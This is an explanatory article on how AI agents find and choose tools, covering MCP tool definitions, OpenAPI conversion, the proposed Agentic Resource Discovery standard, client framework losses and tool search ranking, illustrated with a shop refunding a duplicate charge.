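# How AI agents find, choose and combine tools, and why poorly described interfaces go unused

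## What an agent sees of a tool

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished the task. A tool is a function that the model can ask the surrounding software to run. Most tools connect to other people's programs, such as a calendar, a database or a payments service, through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or an action from another. The word "agent" has no settled definition. Weber (2026) found in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that some authors apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others reserve it for systems that use tools, make plans or control their own flow of execution. Weber describes the looping kind as the reason-and-act loop.

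Without tools, a language model can only produce text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes the usual result, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one. Tools let the model carry out the steps itself, but nearly everything it knows about each tool comes from a short description that someone else wrote, quite possibly for readers who already knew the software. If the description is poor, the agent may not use a working interface, or may use it for the wrong job.

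### One request, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop connects its customer-service agent to the shop's order database and a payments company's API. A user asks the agent to refund the duplicate charge on order 4417.

Before the model produces anything, the shop's software assembles a prompt from general instructions, the user's message and a definition of each tool. A tool definition consists of a name, a description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the fields a call takes and their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions that accompanies a request. They take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and OpenAI bills them as input. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's service similarly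 puts the definitions into a special system prompt, so the model sees each tool as text alongside the rest of the prompt.

The model can now answer the user directly or write a tool call, a short structured passage. In the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, this passage holds an identifier, the tool's name and the input. For order 4417, a sensible first call goes to `get_order`, a lookup tool, with 4417 as its argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model only emits the request and that other code carries it out. That code also holds the passwords and the addresses of the services.

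The shop's software runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation as text, with a reference to the call it belongs to. It then resends the definitions and the original prompt to the model, along with the call and the result. The model reads all this and writes the next step. If the result lists two charges of $38.50, eleven seconds apart, that step should be a refund of the second charge. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

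The model receives nothing else. It has no access to the payments company's source code or its engineers' knowledge unless somebody puts that information into the prompt or a tool returns it.

### A complete definition

The payments company does offer refunds. Its engineers book every change to a past charge as an "adjustment", so the operation that issues refunds has the name `adj_create`. Here is the whole definition, in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers list their tools and clients call them:

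```json
{
  "name": "adj_create",
  "description": "Creates adj record",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "txn_ref": { "type": "string" },
      "amt": { "type": "integer" },
      "rsn_cd": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["txn_ref", "amt"]
  }
}
```

The `name` is the identifier the model must write to call the tool. The Model Context Protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), recommends that names be unique within a server and at most 128 characters long, using only unaccented letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. It does not require names to mean anything to an outsider.

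The `description` is optional free text. The protocol's November 2025 schema, reproduced on Docs.rs in the documentation for a programming library, requires only the name and the input schema, and likens the description to a "hint" for the model.

The `inputSchema` uses JSON Schema, a common notation for the shape of structured data. It lists three fields and their types under `properties`, and the two fields that every call must include under `required`. Software can use this to check that `amt` is a whole number. Each field could have a description, but none does here, so neither software nor a model can tell from the schema whether 38 means dollars or cents, which codes `rsn_cd` accepts, or whether `txn_ref` is the order number or the charge number.

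A server may also give a tool a `title` and `icons` for display to people, an `outputSchema` that declares what the tool returns, and `annotations` that describe its behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. OpenAI and Anthropic use nearly the same structure in their own interfaces, where the input schema is called `parameters` (OpenAI) or `input_schema` (Anthropic).

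Anthropic and OpenAI both publish advice that `adj_create` doesn't follow. Anthropic gives a good and a poor definition of one tool, `get_stock_price`. The poor one has a single sentence, about getting the stock price for a ticker, and leaves the input field unexplained. The good one has five sentences, which explain which ticker symbols are valid, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, when to use the tool and what it will not return. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and suggests at least three or four sentences, but gives no measurements alongside the advice. OpenAI proposes an "intern test" of whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. `adj_create` would fail this test because its description, "Creates adj record", doesn't explain what an adj record is.

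### Where definitions come from

Many web services had a machine-readable description, usually in the OpenAPI format, before agents came along. OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines a standard way of describing any HTTP API, whatever programming language lies behind it. Swagger's *OpenAPI Specification* says the format is meant to let people and computers understand a service "without access to source code". Apideck's *What is OpenAPI?* walks through the standard sample, an imaginary pet shop. The entry for one operation gives its web path (`/pets`), a summary ("List all pets"), an identifier (`listPets`) and a parameter, `limit`, with a note on how many items it can return. Some programs convert such a file into tool definitions, one per operation. The Japanese technology outlet @IT, which discusses several of them, notes that older programs for turning an OpenAPI file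 into client code follow fixed rules, whereas an agent interprets the wording to judge which operation to use. A summary like "Creates adj record" does a code generator no harm, but an agent that gets it in a tool definition has little else to go on.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that after OpenAI introduced function calling in 2023, developers still had to write separate login, data conversion and error handling for every service they connected. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 to replace that work with one protocol. An application such as a chat program contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers that each offer some tools. The client mainly uses two requests. It sends `tools/list` to get an array of tool definitions like the one above from a server. It sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and the arguments the model wrote, and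 the server returns the content of the result, with a flag if the call failed. MCP is designed so that the model chooses which tool to call and when.

The protocol's latest revision dates from 28 July 2026. The project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, which indicates how many developers build on the protocol but not how often agents call tools. Most of the changes listed in *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) concern transport. The revision removes the opening handshake and the session, so each request is self-contained. A server's tool list may still depend on the caller's permissions but no longer on the connection. Servers should return the list in the same order each time and must include a hint about how long it stays fresh, so that clients can cache it.

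A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can no longer rely on a session. Instead, it gives the model an identifier, which the model has to pass back in later calls. Under the specification's design guidance, developers should state in the tool's description how long the basket lasts. Descriptions therefore matter a little more than before, but the protocol still does not check their quality.

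### Choosing without seeing the code

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, a study of MCP tool descriptions, put the agent's position into symbols. They write a tool as a tuple, an ordered list, of four parts:

tᵢ = ⟨nameᵢ, descᵢ, schemaᵢ, implᵢ⟩

The first three are the name, the description and the input schema. The fourth is the implementation, the code that runs when somebody calls the tool, and the model has no access to it. What the model can observe is only Mᵢ = ⟨nameᵢ, descᵢ, schemaᵢ⟩. Given a user's query q and this metadata for every tool in the available set T, the model either selects a tool or selects nothing, which Wang and colleagues write as ⊥. When it selects a tool, it takes the most probable one:

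t̂ = argmax P(tᵢ | q, Mᵢ)

An agent chooses a tool without seeing its code. Two tools with identical code but different descriptions can therefore have very different chances of being chosen, and a tool whose code does exactly what the user wants is no more likely to be chosen unless its text makes this clear.

Let t* be the tool that is in fact right for the query. Two failures follow:

- *Missed invocation*: t* is in T, but t̂ = ⊥. The right tool is available and the model calls none. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a description so unspecific that the tool's probability stays below some threshold.
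- *Wrong selection* (they call it erroneous selection): t* is in T, but t̂ is some other tool. Here a rival's description matches the query better than the description of the right tool does.

The refund can fail in either way. The agent may find the two charges, see no tool that mentions refunds, and tell the user to contact the payments company. Or the shop's order system may also offer `cancel_order`, described as "Cancels an order and returns the customer's money". That fits the request far better than "Creates adj record", the description of `adj_create`, but an agent that calls `cancel_order` refunds both charges and cancels goods the customer wanted to keep. The definition of `adj_create` is the same in both cases, and only the other available tools differ.

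The formula scores each tool on its own metadata and requires it to pass a threshold, whereas a language model reads all the definitions together and need not contain any explicit threshold. The formula is therefore better taken as a way to name the failures than as a description of what happens inside the model. It also covers only the choice of tool, so an agent that picks `adj_create` but then enters 38 where the API expects 3850 cents still counts as successful.

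The MCP specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. This lets a person stop a mistaken `cancel_order` call when it comes up for approval. The safeguard doesn't catch a missed invocation, because there is no call to review.

### The developer and the agent

Programmers have always coped with names like `adj_create`. A developer who connects a shop to the payments API reads the documentation once, asks a colleague what an adj record is, tries the operation on a test account and writes code that calls it whenever a refund is due. After that, the shop's refunds would still go through even if the payments company deleted the description.

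An agent rereads the tool definitions each time it plans a step, because they are part of the model's input. A vague description takes a developer an afternoon to work out, but an agent can misread it on every request, and not always in the same way. If the payments company rewords the description, agents can change their behaviour as soon as their software fetches the new list, even though nobody at the shop has changed any code.

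The shop's developer can, however, write into the agent's instructions that refunds go through `adj_create`, which serves the same purpose as a colleague's explanation. OpenAI recommends using the system prompt to describe when to use each function and when not to. But developers can only write such notes for tools they already know about, and Hou and colleagues list as one of MCP's advantages that agents can discover and combine tools without a predefined mapping.

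### Three ways to be invisible

Both failures can occur only if the right tool is in T. That is a strong assumption if T means the tools whose definitions are in the context window, because a suitable existing interface can be left out at three points.

`adj_create` may *never be listed*. The payments company may not have published it as a tool, or the shop may not have connected its agent to the right server. The server may also leave it off the list because the agent's credentials do not cover refunds.

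A tool may be listed but never retrieved. An agent with access to many tools often uses tool search, which keeps most definitions out of the context window and fetches only those that match a query. A search for "refund duplicate charge" may miss a tool described as "Creates adj record" because the two phrases share no words.

The model may also have a tool's definition in context and still *pass over* the tool, either by calling no tool when it needs one or by choosing the wrong one.

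The payments company can't easily tell these cases apart, because it records calls and none of these cases produces a call to `adj_create`. @IT remarks that an API which agents don't discover might as well not exist for them. The cases need different remedies, though. A better description can help a search find `adj_create` and help a model choose it, but it doesn't help if nobody has put the operation on a list.

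## How tools are published and reach an agent

Most tools reach an agent because a person installs them. At the online shop, a developer has to find out that the payments company runs an MCP server, decide whether to trust it, enter its address and a credential in the agent's configuration, and update the entry when either changes. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, a proposed search standard for tools, describes the same steps in its introduction and calls the current process "mostly manual".

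The agent's MCP client then requests the tool list from every server in the configuration and no others. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, contrasts this kind of static configuration before a task with searching during the task, when the agent needs something.

Manual installation means somebody has looked at the server before an agent can move money through it, but it also limits the agent to tasks the developer foresaw. If a customer asks for a customs form and the developer didn't foresee that request, the shop's agent has no tool for it, even if the parcel carrier publishes one.

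A developer who doesn't know a suitable server can look in a registry, a searchable catalogue of tools or tool servers. Estimates of how many are available vary enormously. AI Central's *The Agentic Yellow Pages* puts MCP servers, agents and APIs together in the hundreds of thousands, without naming a source, while API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* counts 672 reachable MCP servers among the API providers that this research site tracks. No single registry covers everything. Google wrote in June 2026 that many platforms have their own registries but that these remain "fragmented and siloed", so if a company lists its server in only one, agents that use another may not find it.

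### Turning an OpenAPI file into tools

The payments company must also have an MCP server in the first place. If it already has an OpenAPI file, it can generate one. @IT names Speakeasy, FastMCP and openapi-mcp-generator as programs that do this without any change to the API itself. In the invented example, the company's file contains this entry, above a list of the fields that a request takes:

```yaml
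/v2/adjustments:
  post:
    operationId: adj_create
    summary: Creates adj record
```

A converter typically copies the operation's identifier into the tool's `name`, copies the operation's summary into the `description`, and builds the `inputSchema` from the request's fields. This produces the poor definition of `adj_create` from the previous section.

Conversion also produces too many tools. @IT points out that an API with 200 endpoints becomes 200 tools, and their definitions crowd the context window. @IT mentions a redesign that puts 63 operations behind five tools and fetches an operation's schema only when the agent needs it. This saves space, but five descriptions must now cover all 63 operations. If none of them mentions refunds, a model has no reason to open the tool that contains `adj_create`.

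@IT therefore treats conversion as a starting point. People still have to set permissions, handle errors, merge endpoints into sensible tools and rewrite the descriptions. FastMCP's own documentation, which @IT cites, gives similar advice and says that servers designed by people perform better for complex APIs.

### Agentic Resource Discovery

On 17 June 2026 Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face and seven other companies announced Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a proposal to let agents find tools that nobody has installed for them. A publisher describes its tools in a file on its own web domain, registries collect these files, and an agent searches a registry in plain language when it needs something. The current version of *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), 0.91 of 26 August, is still a proposal. It compares this approach to the way search engines find web pages, and argues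 that neither installing each agent by hand nor putting every description into the context window will work once there are thousands or millions of agents.

**The manifest.** The publisher's file is called a manifest. In version 0.91 it has the name `ard.json` and sits in the `/.well-known/` folder of the domain, where software knows to look for it. Earlier drafts used the name `ai-catalog.json`. An entry for the payments company could look like this:

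```json
{
  "entries": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:payments.example:merchant:payments",
      "displayName": "Payments server for merchants",
      "type": "application/mcp-server-card+json",
      "url": "https://payments.example/mcp/server-card.json",
      "description": "Looks up charges and refunds them in full or in part.",
      "representativeQueries": [
        "refund a duplicate charge on an order",
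        "give a customer back part of a payment"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

An earlier draft, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), sets out the fields in detail, and the August version keeps existing manifests valid. Every entry needs a `displayName`, an `identifier` that contains the publisher's domain, and a `type` that specifies whether the entry is an MCP server, another agent or something else. It also needs either `url`, the address of the full description, or `data`, which holds that description in the manifest itself, but not both.

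Everything else is optional, including the two fields with the most useful text, the description and `representativeQueries`. `representativeQueries` holds sample requests in ordinary language, preferably two to five. Registries use them to build embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), so a search can match requests that mean similar things in different words. A sample query about duplicate charges would give a registry the customer's vocabulary, which "Creates adj record" lacks. A manifest with no sample queries or description can still meet the formal requirements, but a registry then has little more than a name to match.

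**Crawling and search.** Publishers can rely on the standard location or point to the manifest from their site's `robots.txt` file, from the header of a web page or from a record in the domain name system. Every registry must be able to crawl the web for manifests. It may also scan software repositories. It then offers a search address, `/search`, to which a client sends a request such as this one:

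```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "refund a duplicate card charge",
    "filter": { "type": ["application/mcp-server-card+json"] }
  },
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

The registry returns matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100, and can refer the client to other registries. Bu and colleagues forbid clients to treat the score as a rating of trust or safety. An entry must match the search text and meet every condition in the filter. If the shop's client asks only for publishers with a particular security audit, an entry that doesn't list the audit is excluded, however well its description matches the text.

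**The trust manifest.** Publishers can include proof of their identity in an optional part of the entry, the `trustManifest`. It must state an identity whose domain matches the one in the entry's identifier, and it can include audit reports and a digital signature. To check a signature, a client fetches the publisher's public keys from the address given as the identity. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* points out that this check is circular if an intruder who can alter the catalogue can also replace the keys at that address. Even a correctly signed entry can contain a false description.

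ARD's part ends when the client has picked an entry. The client then connects in whatever way the resource requires, including any login. If the resource is an MCP server, the client sends it `tools/list`, as it would to a server that a person had installed.

The sample queries in the manifest may bring the shop's agent to the payments server, but the model then reads the server's own definitions and finds the old description of `adj_create`, "Creates adj record". The company would have to rewrite both the manifest and the tool description. An agent may also never search at all, because ARD lets whoever designs the client decide when to search.

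### Who uses it so far

Some companies already offer search. AI Central reports that GitHub's Agent Finder is available on all plans of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, and searches either a curated public catalogue or a company's private registry. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, built its Discover tool on its existing index. Google said in June that its Agent Platform would support ARD natively "in the coming months".

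Manifests are much rarer. According to AI Central, a census of 39 domains, including those of all eleven companies, found none on the day after the announcement. By 31 July, API Evangelist reports in *ARD* (2026), nine publishers, including Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face, had a manifest among the 37,751 domains that answered, or about one domain in 4,200. Four of the nine passed the project's own conformance tool, but API Evangelist rated none as fully conformant. Two failed because their identifiers began with `urn:ai:`, the prefix that the project had prescribed before it changed to `urn:air:`. Four manifests omitted the optional sample queries, and two omitted the optional descriptions.

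These numbers cover the API providers in one catalogue four weeks before version 0.91 came out. The longer write-up, *The ARD Standard* (2026), carries a notice that API Evangelist generated it with AI from open data. The count misses some publishers, such as the personal site of Suganthan Mohanadasan, which had served a manifest since June. Even so, adoption would have to be many times higher before an agent could expect to find an ordinary company through ARD.

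API Evangelist also tested four registries. None referred clients to another operator's registry, and clients queried the four only if a developer had set this up by hand. AI Central's account suggests at least one exception, Copilot, which can load what Agent Finder returns. For other clients, a developer still has to connect the registry by hand, though this is less work than connecting every server.

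### A manifest that registries could not fetch

A publisher can write good entries and still reach no one. This happened to 0xinsider, a site with data on trades at the prediction market Polymarket. In September 2026 its developer rebuilt the manifest for version 0.91. It had nine entries, two for MCP servers and seven for skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. The developer spent more time on the sample queries than on any other field.

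The site's firewall challenges visitors that don't look like a web browser, except for verified crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Registries aren't verified. When an unverified, non-browser client requested `ard.json`, the firewall returned status code 429, which normally means "too many requests". The older `ai-catalog.json` in the same folder returned 200, the code for success. Adding one line to the firewall's rules fixed the problem, but a developer who opened the file in a browser would not have seen the error.

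The developer then queried the registry at ora.ai on 23 September, but the search didn't return 0xinsider. A search for the site's name did find it, but only through entries that ora.ai had written under its own identifiers. The registry had not yet taken in the nine entries, so their carefully written sample queries had no effect.

These findings come from one site and one registry in one month, but others have run into the same obstacle. In *I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site*, Mohanadasan (2026) describes how Cloudflare, the site's own protection service, refused the official conformance tool with a 403 error. The tool identified itself with the default name of a Python library, which Cloudflare's rules treat as a hostile bot. Browsers, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and even a client that gave no name all got the file. API Evangelist found the same problem in search, where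 one of the four registries blocked clients other than browsers, including the official test tool.

Once the file was reachable, the standard partly worked for Mohanadasan. When asked about searching a blog, Hugging Face's client read the manifest and returned the site's entries. But Mohanadasan had given the client the site's address, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find the site unaided. When asked for a way to transcribe audio, which the site doesn't offer, the client still returned the blog's MCP server. Mohanadasan also found that Hugging Face's published catalogue listed a dead address for its own registry, which was running at a different address.

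### What client frameworks change

Most developers build agents with a client framework, a library that receives the server's messages and turns them into the model's input. The framework can lose part of a message even when the message is valid.

Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, measured this for tool results. Besides plain text and the error flag, an MCP result can contain a structured object with named fields and richer content such as images or links to files. Patodiya wrote 18 fixed results and sent each through four Python frameworks, from Google, LangChain, Microsoft and OpenAI. A test program recorded what each framework gave the application and what it prepared for the model. For three frameworks, it also recorded the request that would go to the model's provider. It ran every combination three times and got the same readings each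 time.

The program then checked whether a particular piece of information was still where other software would look for it. It counted a divergence when at least one framework kept the information at a given stage and another lost it. Fourteen of the 18 results counted towards the main finding, and 13 of them produced a divergence: four with structured values, two with error flags and seven with rich content. The exception was a plain-text result, which came through all four frameworks intact. On the side that faces the model, Patodiya found the following with default settings:

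| Framework | Structured values still in a field of their own | Error status | Rich content complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | 4 of 4 | kept | 8 of 8 |
| LangChain MCP Adapters | 1 of 4 | kept as a message status | 1 of 8 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 0 of 4 | error kept at first, but its marker missing from the request to the provider | 1 of 8 |
| OpenAI Agents | 1 of 4 | kept for the application, but missing on the way to the model | 1 of 8 |

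The table makes some frameworks look worse than they may be in practice. OpenAI's framework added empty optional fields to most of the rich results, and the strict test counted this as a change. When Patodiya ignored such fields, the framework's score rose from one to seven out of eight. Structured values also often survived as text instead of in a separate field, and a program can recover many of them by reading the text. Across 96 readings, Patodiya's reader found the correct value or correctly found none 49 times when it looked only in the proper field and 74 times when it could fall back on the text. But with the fallback it also returned five wrong values, and nine values for fields the server never sent.

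In one test, a result's structured object contained the decision "deny", while its text contained "allow". By default, OpenAI's framework passed on only the text, so the reader got "allow". A documented setting changed the answer to "deny". With a comparable addition, LangChain's framework passed on both, which at least exposed the conflict.

At the shop, the payments server might refuse a refund, set the error flag and return the text "adj record processed". If the framework drops the flag, the model receives only text that sounds like success. The server's developer can guard against this by writing "Refund refused, no money returned" in the text as well as setting the flag, since all four frameworks preserved plain text.

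Patodiya called no model, so the study doesn't show how often such changes cause an agent to make mistakes. The 18 results are constructed cases, so they don't show how common the losses are in real use. They also follow the November 2025 version of MCP, and newer releases of the frameworks may behave differently. Most importantly for descriptions, the study tested results but not tool definitions, so it remains unclear whether frameworks shorten or alter a tool's description. A server's developer can't easily find out. Patodiya notes that the MCP project acknowledges in its August 2026 roadmap that, even for results, this developer cannot know which form a client presents to the model.

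### What better wording can repair

The payments company can fix many of its problems by writing better descriptions. A clear summary in the OpenAPI file carries over into every tool that a converter makes from it, and sample queries give a registry the words customers use. Neither helps if a firewall blocks registries or a registry hasn't read the manifest. To detect those problems, the company has to fetch its own file with an ordinary program instead of a browser, and then search the registry for its own entries.

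The payments company can't fully control whether agents find its tools. Many businesses may want their agents to find only approved tools, and the Agent Finder Project describes a private registry as a way to enforce this. Employees' agents search only that registry, so whoever runs it determines what they can find. If the shop's owners set one up and leave out the payments company, the shop's agent would tell customers to ask somebody else for their refund, even if the company's manifest were perfect.

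## How an agent searches a large collection of tools

The online shop has since connected a parcel carrier, an accounting program and a warehouse, and its agent now has access to 200 tools. The shop's software can still put every tool definition into the context window, or it can leave most of them out and rely on tool search. With tool search, `adj_create` must appear in a short list of results before the model reads its description, "Creates adj record".

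### Why developers hold definitions back

Tool definitions take up many tokens, the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and providers bill for. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* described an agent connected to five common MCP servers, whose 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools accounted for 26,000 of these and Slack's 11 for 21,000. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens before anyone trimmed them. With tool search, the model starts with about 500 tokens for the search tool and later reads perhaps 3,000 more for the few tools it finds.

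Some collections are too large for a model's context window. Arcade, a company that runs tools for business agents, has a public catalogue of about 8,200 tools. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) put their employer's catalogue at 1.76 million tokens, which is more than the context window of any model they evaluated.

Search saves less money than these numbers suggest. An agent's software resends the tool definitions with every request, but providers discount text they have recently processed. Microsoft's *Tool search*, about the search feature in its Foundry service, puts the discount at roughly 90%. Partee and colleagues ran the same multi-step office tasks twice, once with a fixed list of 100 tools and once with search over the same 100. Search cut input tokens by 17% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and by 40% in Anthropic's Claude Code,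 but it cut the bill by only 5.5% and 21.8%. For Codex, the margin of error included no saving. The Claude Code figures also overstate the benefit of search, because in those runs Arcade's system kept large tool results out of the conversation as well.

Developers also hope that a shorter list leads to better choices. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, warns that Claude picks tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 available. In Anthropic's internal tests of November 2025, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic did not publish the tasks behind these figures, and both models are now old. The current documentation covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 but gives no accuracy figures for them. The gain was 25 points for Opus 4 but less than nine for the stronger Opus 4.5, which may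 mean that better models handle long lists better.

Newer results fit that reading. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Partee and colleagues counted 276 successes in 327 sessions with search and 273 with the fixed list. With Claude Sonnet 5, they counted 74 successes in 81 sessions with search and 76 with the fixed list. In Microsoft's own tests, accuracy with search stayed about 4% below that of a model with every tool loaded, even after Microsoft had improved the text that the search used. So for recent models and a hundred or so tools, the main reason to use tool search is to save space in the context window.

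### From a query to a definition

In Anthropic's version, the developer sets `defer_loading: true` on each tool the model doesn't need at the start. The shop's software still sends all 200 definitions with every request, because Anthropic's servers need them for the search. The servers leave the deferred tools out of the prompt, so the model at first sees only the search tool and the tools that aren't deferred. Anthropic recommends not deferring the three to five most frequently used tools.

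When the model needs something it doesn't have, it calls the search tool. For order 4417, the input could be:

```json
{ "query": "refund duplicate charge" }
```

The servers compare this query with the names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions of the deferred tools. They return references to the best matches, up to five unless the model sets a higher limit. They then expand each reference into the tool's full definition at that point in the conversation, and the model can call the tool like any other. If nothing matches, the model gets an empty list and no error message.

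The definitions stay available on later turns. However, Anthropic's development kit for agents eventually condenses the older messages in a long conversation, a step called compaction. Anthropic notes that the agent then has to search for the same tools again.

Anthropic also offers a variant in which the model writes a regular expression, a pattern of characters to look for. The pattern `refund|charge` finds any tool whose text contains either word, so it misses `adj_create`. The pattern `ref` finds `adj_create`, but only because the field name `txn_ref` happens to contain those letters.

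Other developers differ mainly in how much the model sees before it searches. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, which covers GPT-5.4 and later, if a developer defers a single function, the model still sees its name and description, so search mostly saves the tokens in its input schema. If the developer defers a whole MCP server, the model sees only the server's name and description. OpenAI recommends this kind of grouping because it saves more tokens. The payments company would therefore have to mention refunds in the server's description, or the model may never open the server.

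Microsoft shows the model only two tools, `tool_search` and `call_tool`. The model needs `call_tool` because many agent programs refuse to run a tool that wasn't on the original list. *Harness Engineering*, a 2026 comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Codex defers tools from MCP servers by default, while an agent called Hermes switches to search only when the definitions from servers and plug-ins would fill more than 10% of the context window.

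### Ranking by keywords

One of Anthropic's two variants, like the search in Codex, ranks tools with BM25, a formula from text search. It rewards a description for each query word it contains, and rare words count for more. For a query Q made up of the words q₁, q₂ and so on, the score of a description D is:

score(D, Q) = Σᵢ IDF(qᵢ) · f(qᵢ, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(qᵢ, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) ]

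- Σᵢ adds up the results for all the words in the query.
- f(qᵢ, D) is the number of times the word qᵢ occurs in D.
- |D| is the length of D in words, and avgdl is the average length of all the descriptions.
- k₁ sets how much a repeated word adds.
- b, between 0 and 1, sets how much a long description loses.

IDF stands for inverse document frequency and measures how rare a word is:

IDF(qᵢ) = ln[ 1 + (N − n(qᵢ) + 0.5) / (n(qᵢ) + 0.5) ]

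Here N is the number of descriptions, n(qᵢ) is the number that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. Some implementations leave out the 1.

The shop has 200 descriptions. For simplicity, the search looks only at these and ignores the names and arguments. "Refund" occurs in 4 of them, "charge" in 10 and "duplicate" in none:

IDF(refund) = ln(1 + 196.5 / 4.5) ≈ 3.80

IDF(charge) = ln(1 + 190.5 / 10.5) ≈ 2.95

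If k₁ is 1.2 and every description has the average length, b has no effect. A word that occurs once then contributes 2.2 / 2.2 = 1 times its IDF.

One of the four descriptions with "refund" belongs to a second payments company, which the shop uses for orders from abroad. It reads "Refunds a charge to the customer's card". The search first applies stemming, which reduces words to a common root, turning "Refunds" into "refund". The description scores 3.80 + 2.95 = 6.75. "Creates adj record" contains none of the three query words and scores 0.

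All ten descriptions that mention a charge score at least 2.95, so `adj_create` is not among the five results returned. The model gets a refund tool, but it belongs to a company that never handled order 4417. If the first company described its tool with its rival's sentence, both words would become slightly more common in the collection and the two tools would tie at about 6.46.

Repeating a keyword in a description brings limited gains. With these settings, three mentions of "refund" count for 1.57 times as much as one, and no number of mentions counts for more than 2.2 times as much. Length also lowers the score. With b at the common value of 0.75, a description twice the average length would score about 4.79 instead of 6.75. A detailed description therefore scores less for each matching word, but it also has more words that a query might contain.

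### Ranking by meaning

BM25 would also give 0 to "Returns money to a buyer", although any shopkeeper would recognise a refund. Embeddings, which registries also use, can close this gap. An embedding model has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, called vectors. The usual way to compare a query's vector q with a description's vector d is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = Σⱼ qⱼ · dⱼ / ( √(Σⱼ qⱼ²) · √(Σⱼ dⱼ²) )

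The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors' numbers at each position j and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means the texts are closer in meaning. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / 25 = 0.96. The same calculation applies to real vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) ranks 1,897 tools this way. Anthropic's built-in search doesn't use embeddings, but a developer can supply one that does.

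An embedding model can use only what a tool's description conveys. The description "Returns money to a buyer" should be fairly close to the query "refund duplicate charge", but "Creates adj record" may not be. "Adj" could stand for "adjustment", "adjective" or "adjacent", and even "Creates adjustment record" hardly suggests that a customer gets money back.

Embedding search can also fail on plain English queries. In *Dynamic ReAct*, Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues (2025) searched a large registry for "send email" with an OpenAI embedding model. Most of the results were tools from Braze, a marketing platform, and the tool that sends mail through Outlook was not in the top ten.

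Gaurav and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4 add likely uses to each description before the search indexed it. With voyage-context-3, an embedding model from Voyage AI, this raised the share of queries with the right tool in the top five from 48% to 60%, but the share for the top ten stayed at 68%. The extra text moved some of the right tools higher within the top ten but, on balance, brought no more of them into it. Combining embeddings with BM25 raised the top-ten share to 72% but lowered the top-five share to 56%. All the percentages they give are multiples of four, so the test may have had as few as 25 queries, in which case four points is a single query.

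*Cartograph* (2026) presents a search system for 22 servers. The system placed the right tool in the top five for 40 of 49 queries, which the developers wrote themselves. Vague text was also the main problem here, as the nine misses were concentrated in servers with automatic summaries such as "Server: hybrid-scraper. Contains 4 tool(s)." The developers found that richer summaries weren't enough while some servers still lacked them.

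Microsoft traced its misses to tool descriptions with words like "get", "manage" or "REST API", which users don't type. It now lets developers attach extra text to a tool that only the search uses. In its tests, this raised the rate at which search found the right tool by about 56%. The shop's developer could use this field to add "refund, give money back, duplicate charge" to `adj_create` without waiting for the payments company. But the model isn't given the extra text, so it still has to infer from "Creates adj record" why the search returned the tool.

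### Scores on ToolRet

Much of the recent work on tool search uses a benchmark called ToolRet. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which merges more than 30 existing datasets into 7,615 search tasks and 43,215 tools, most of them web APIs. Each task pairs a request with the tools that count as correct, a little over two on average.

Two measures are common in research on tool search. Recall at 10 is the share of the correct tools that appear among the first ten results. Completeness at 10 is stricter and counts a search as a success only if all the correct tools are among those ten. If a refund needs one tool to look up the charge and another to pay the money back, a search that returns only the lookup tool has a recall of 50% and a completeness of zero.

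Shi and colleagues tested BM25, many embedding models and several re-rankers, which are slower models that read the request and each candidate tool together and put the candidates in a new order. The table gives completeness at 10, averaged over web APIs, code functions and custom applications:

| Method | Request only | Request plus instruction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22% | 39% |
| NV-Embed-v1, the best embedding model without instructions | 32% | 43% |
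| bge-reranker-v2-gemma, the best re-ranker | 34% | 49% |

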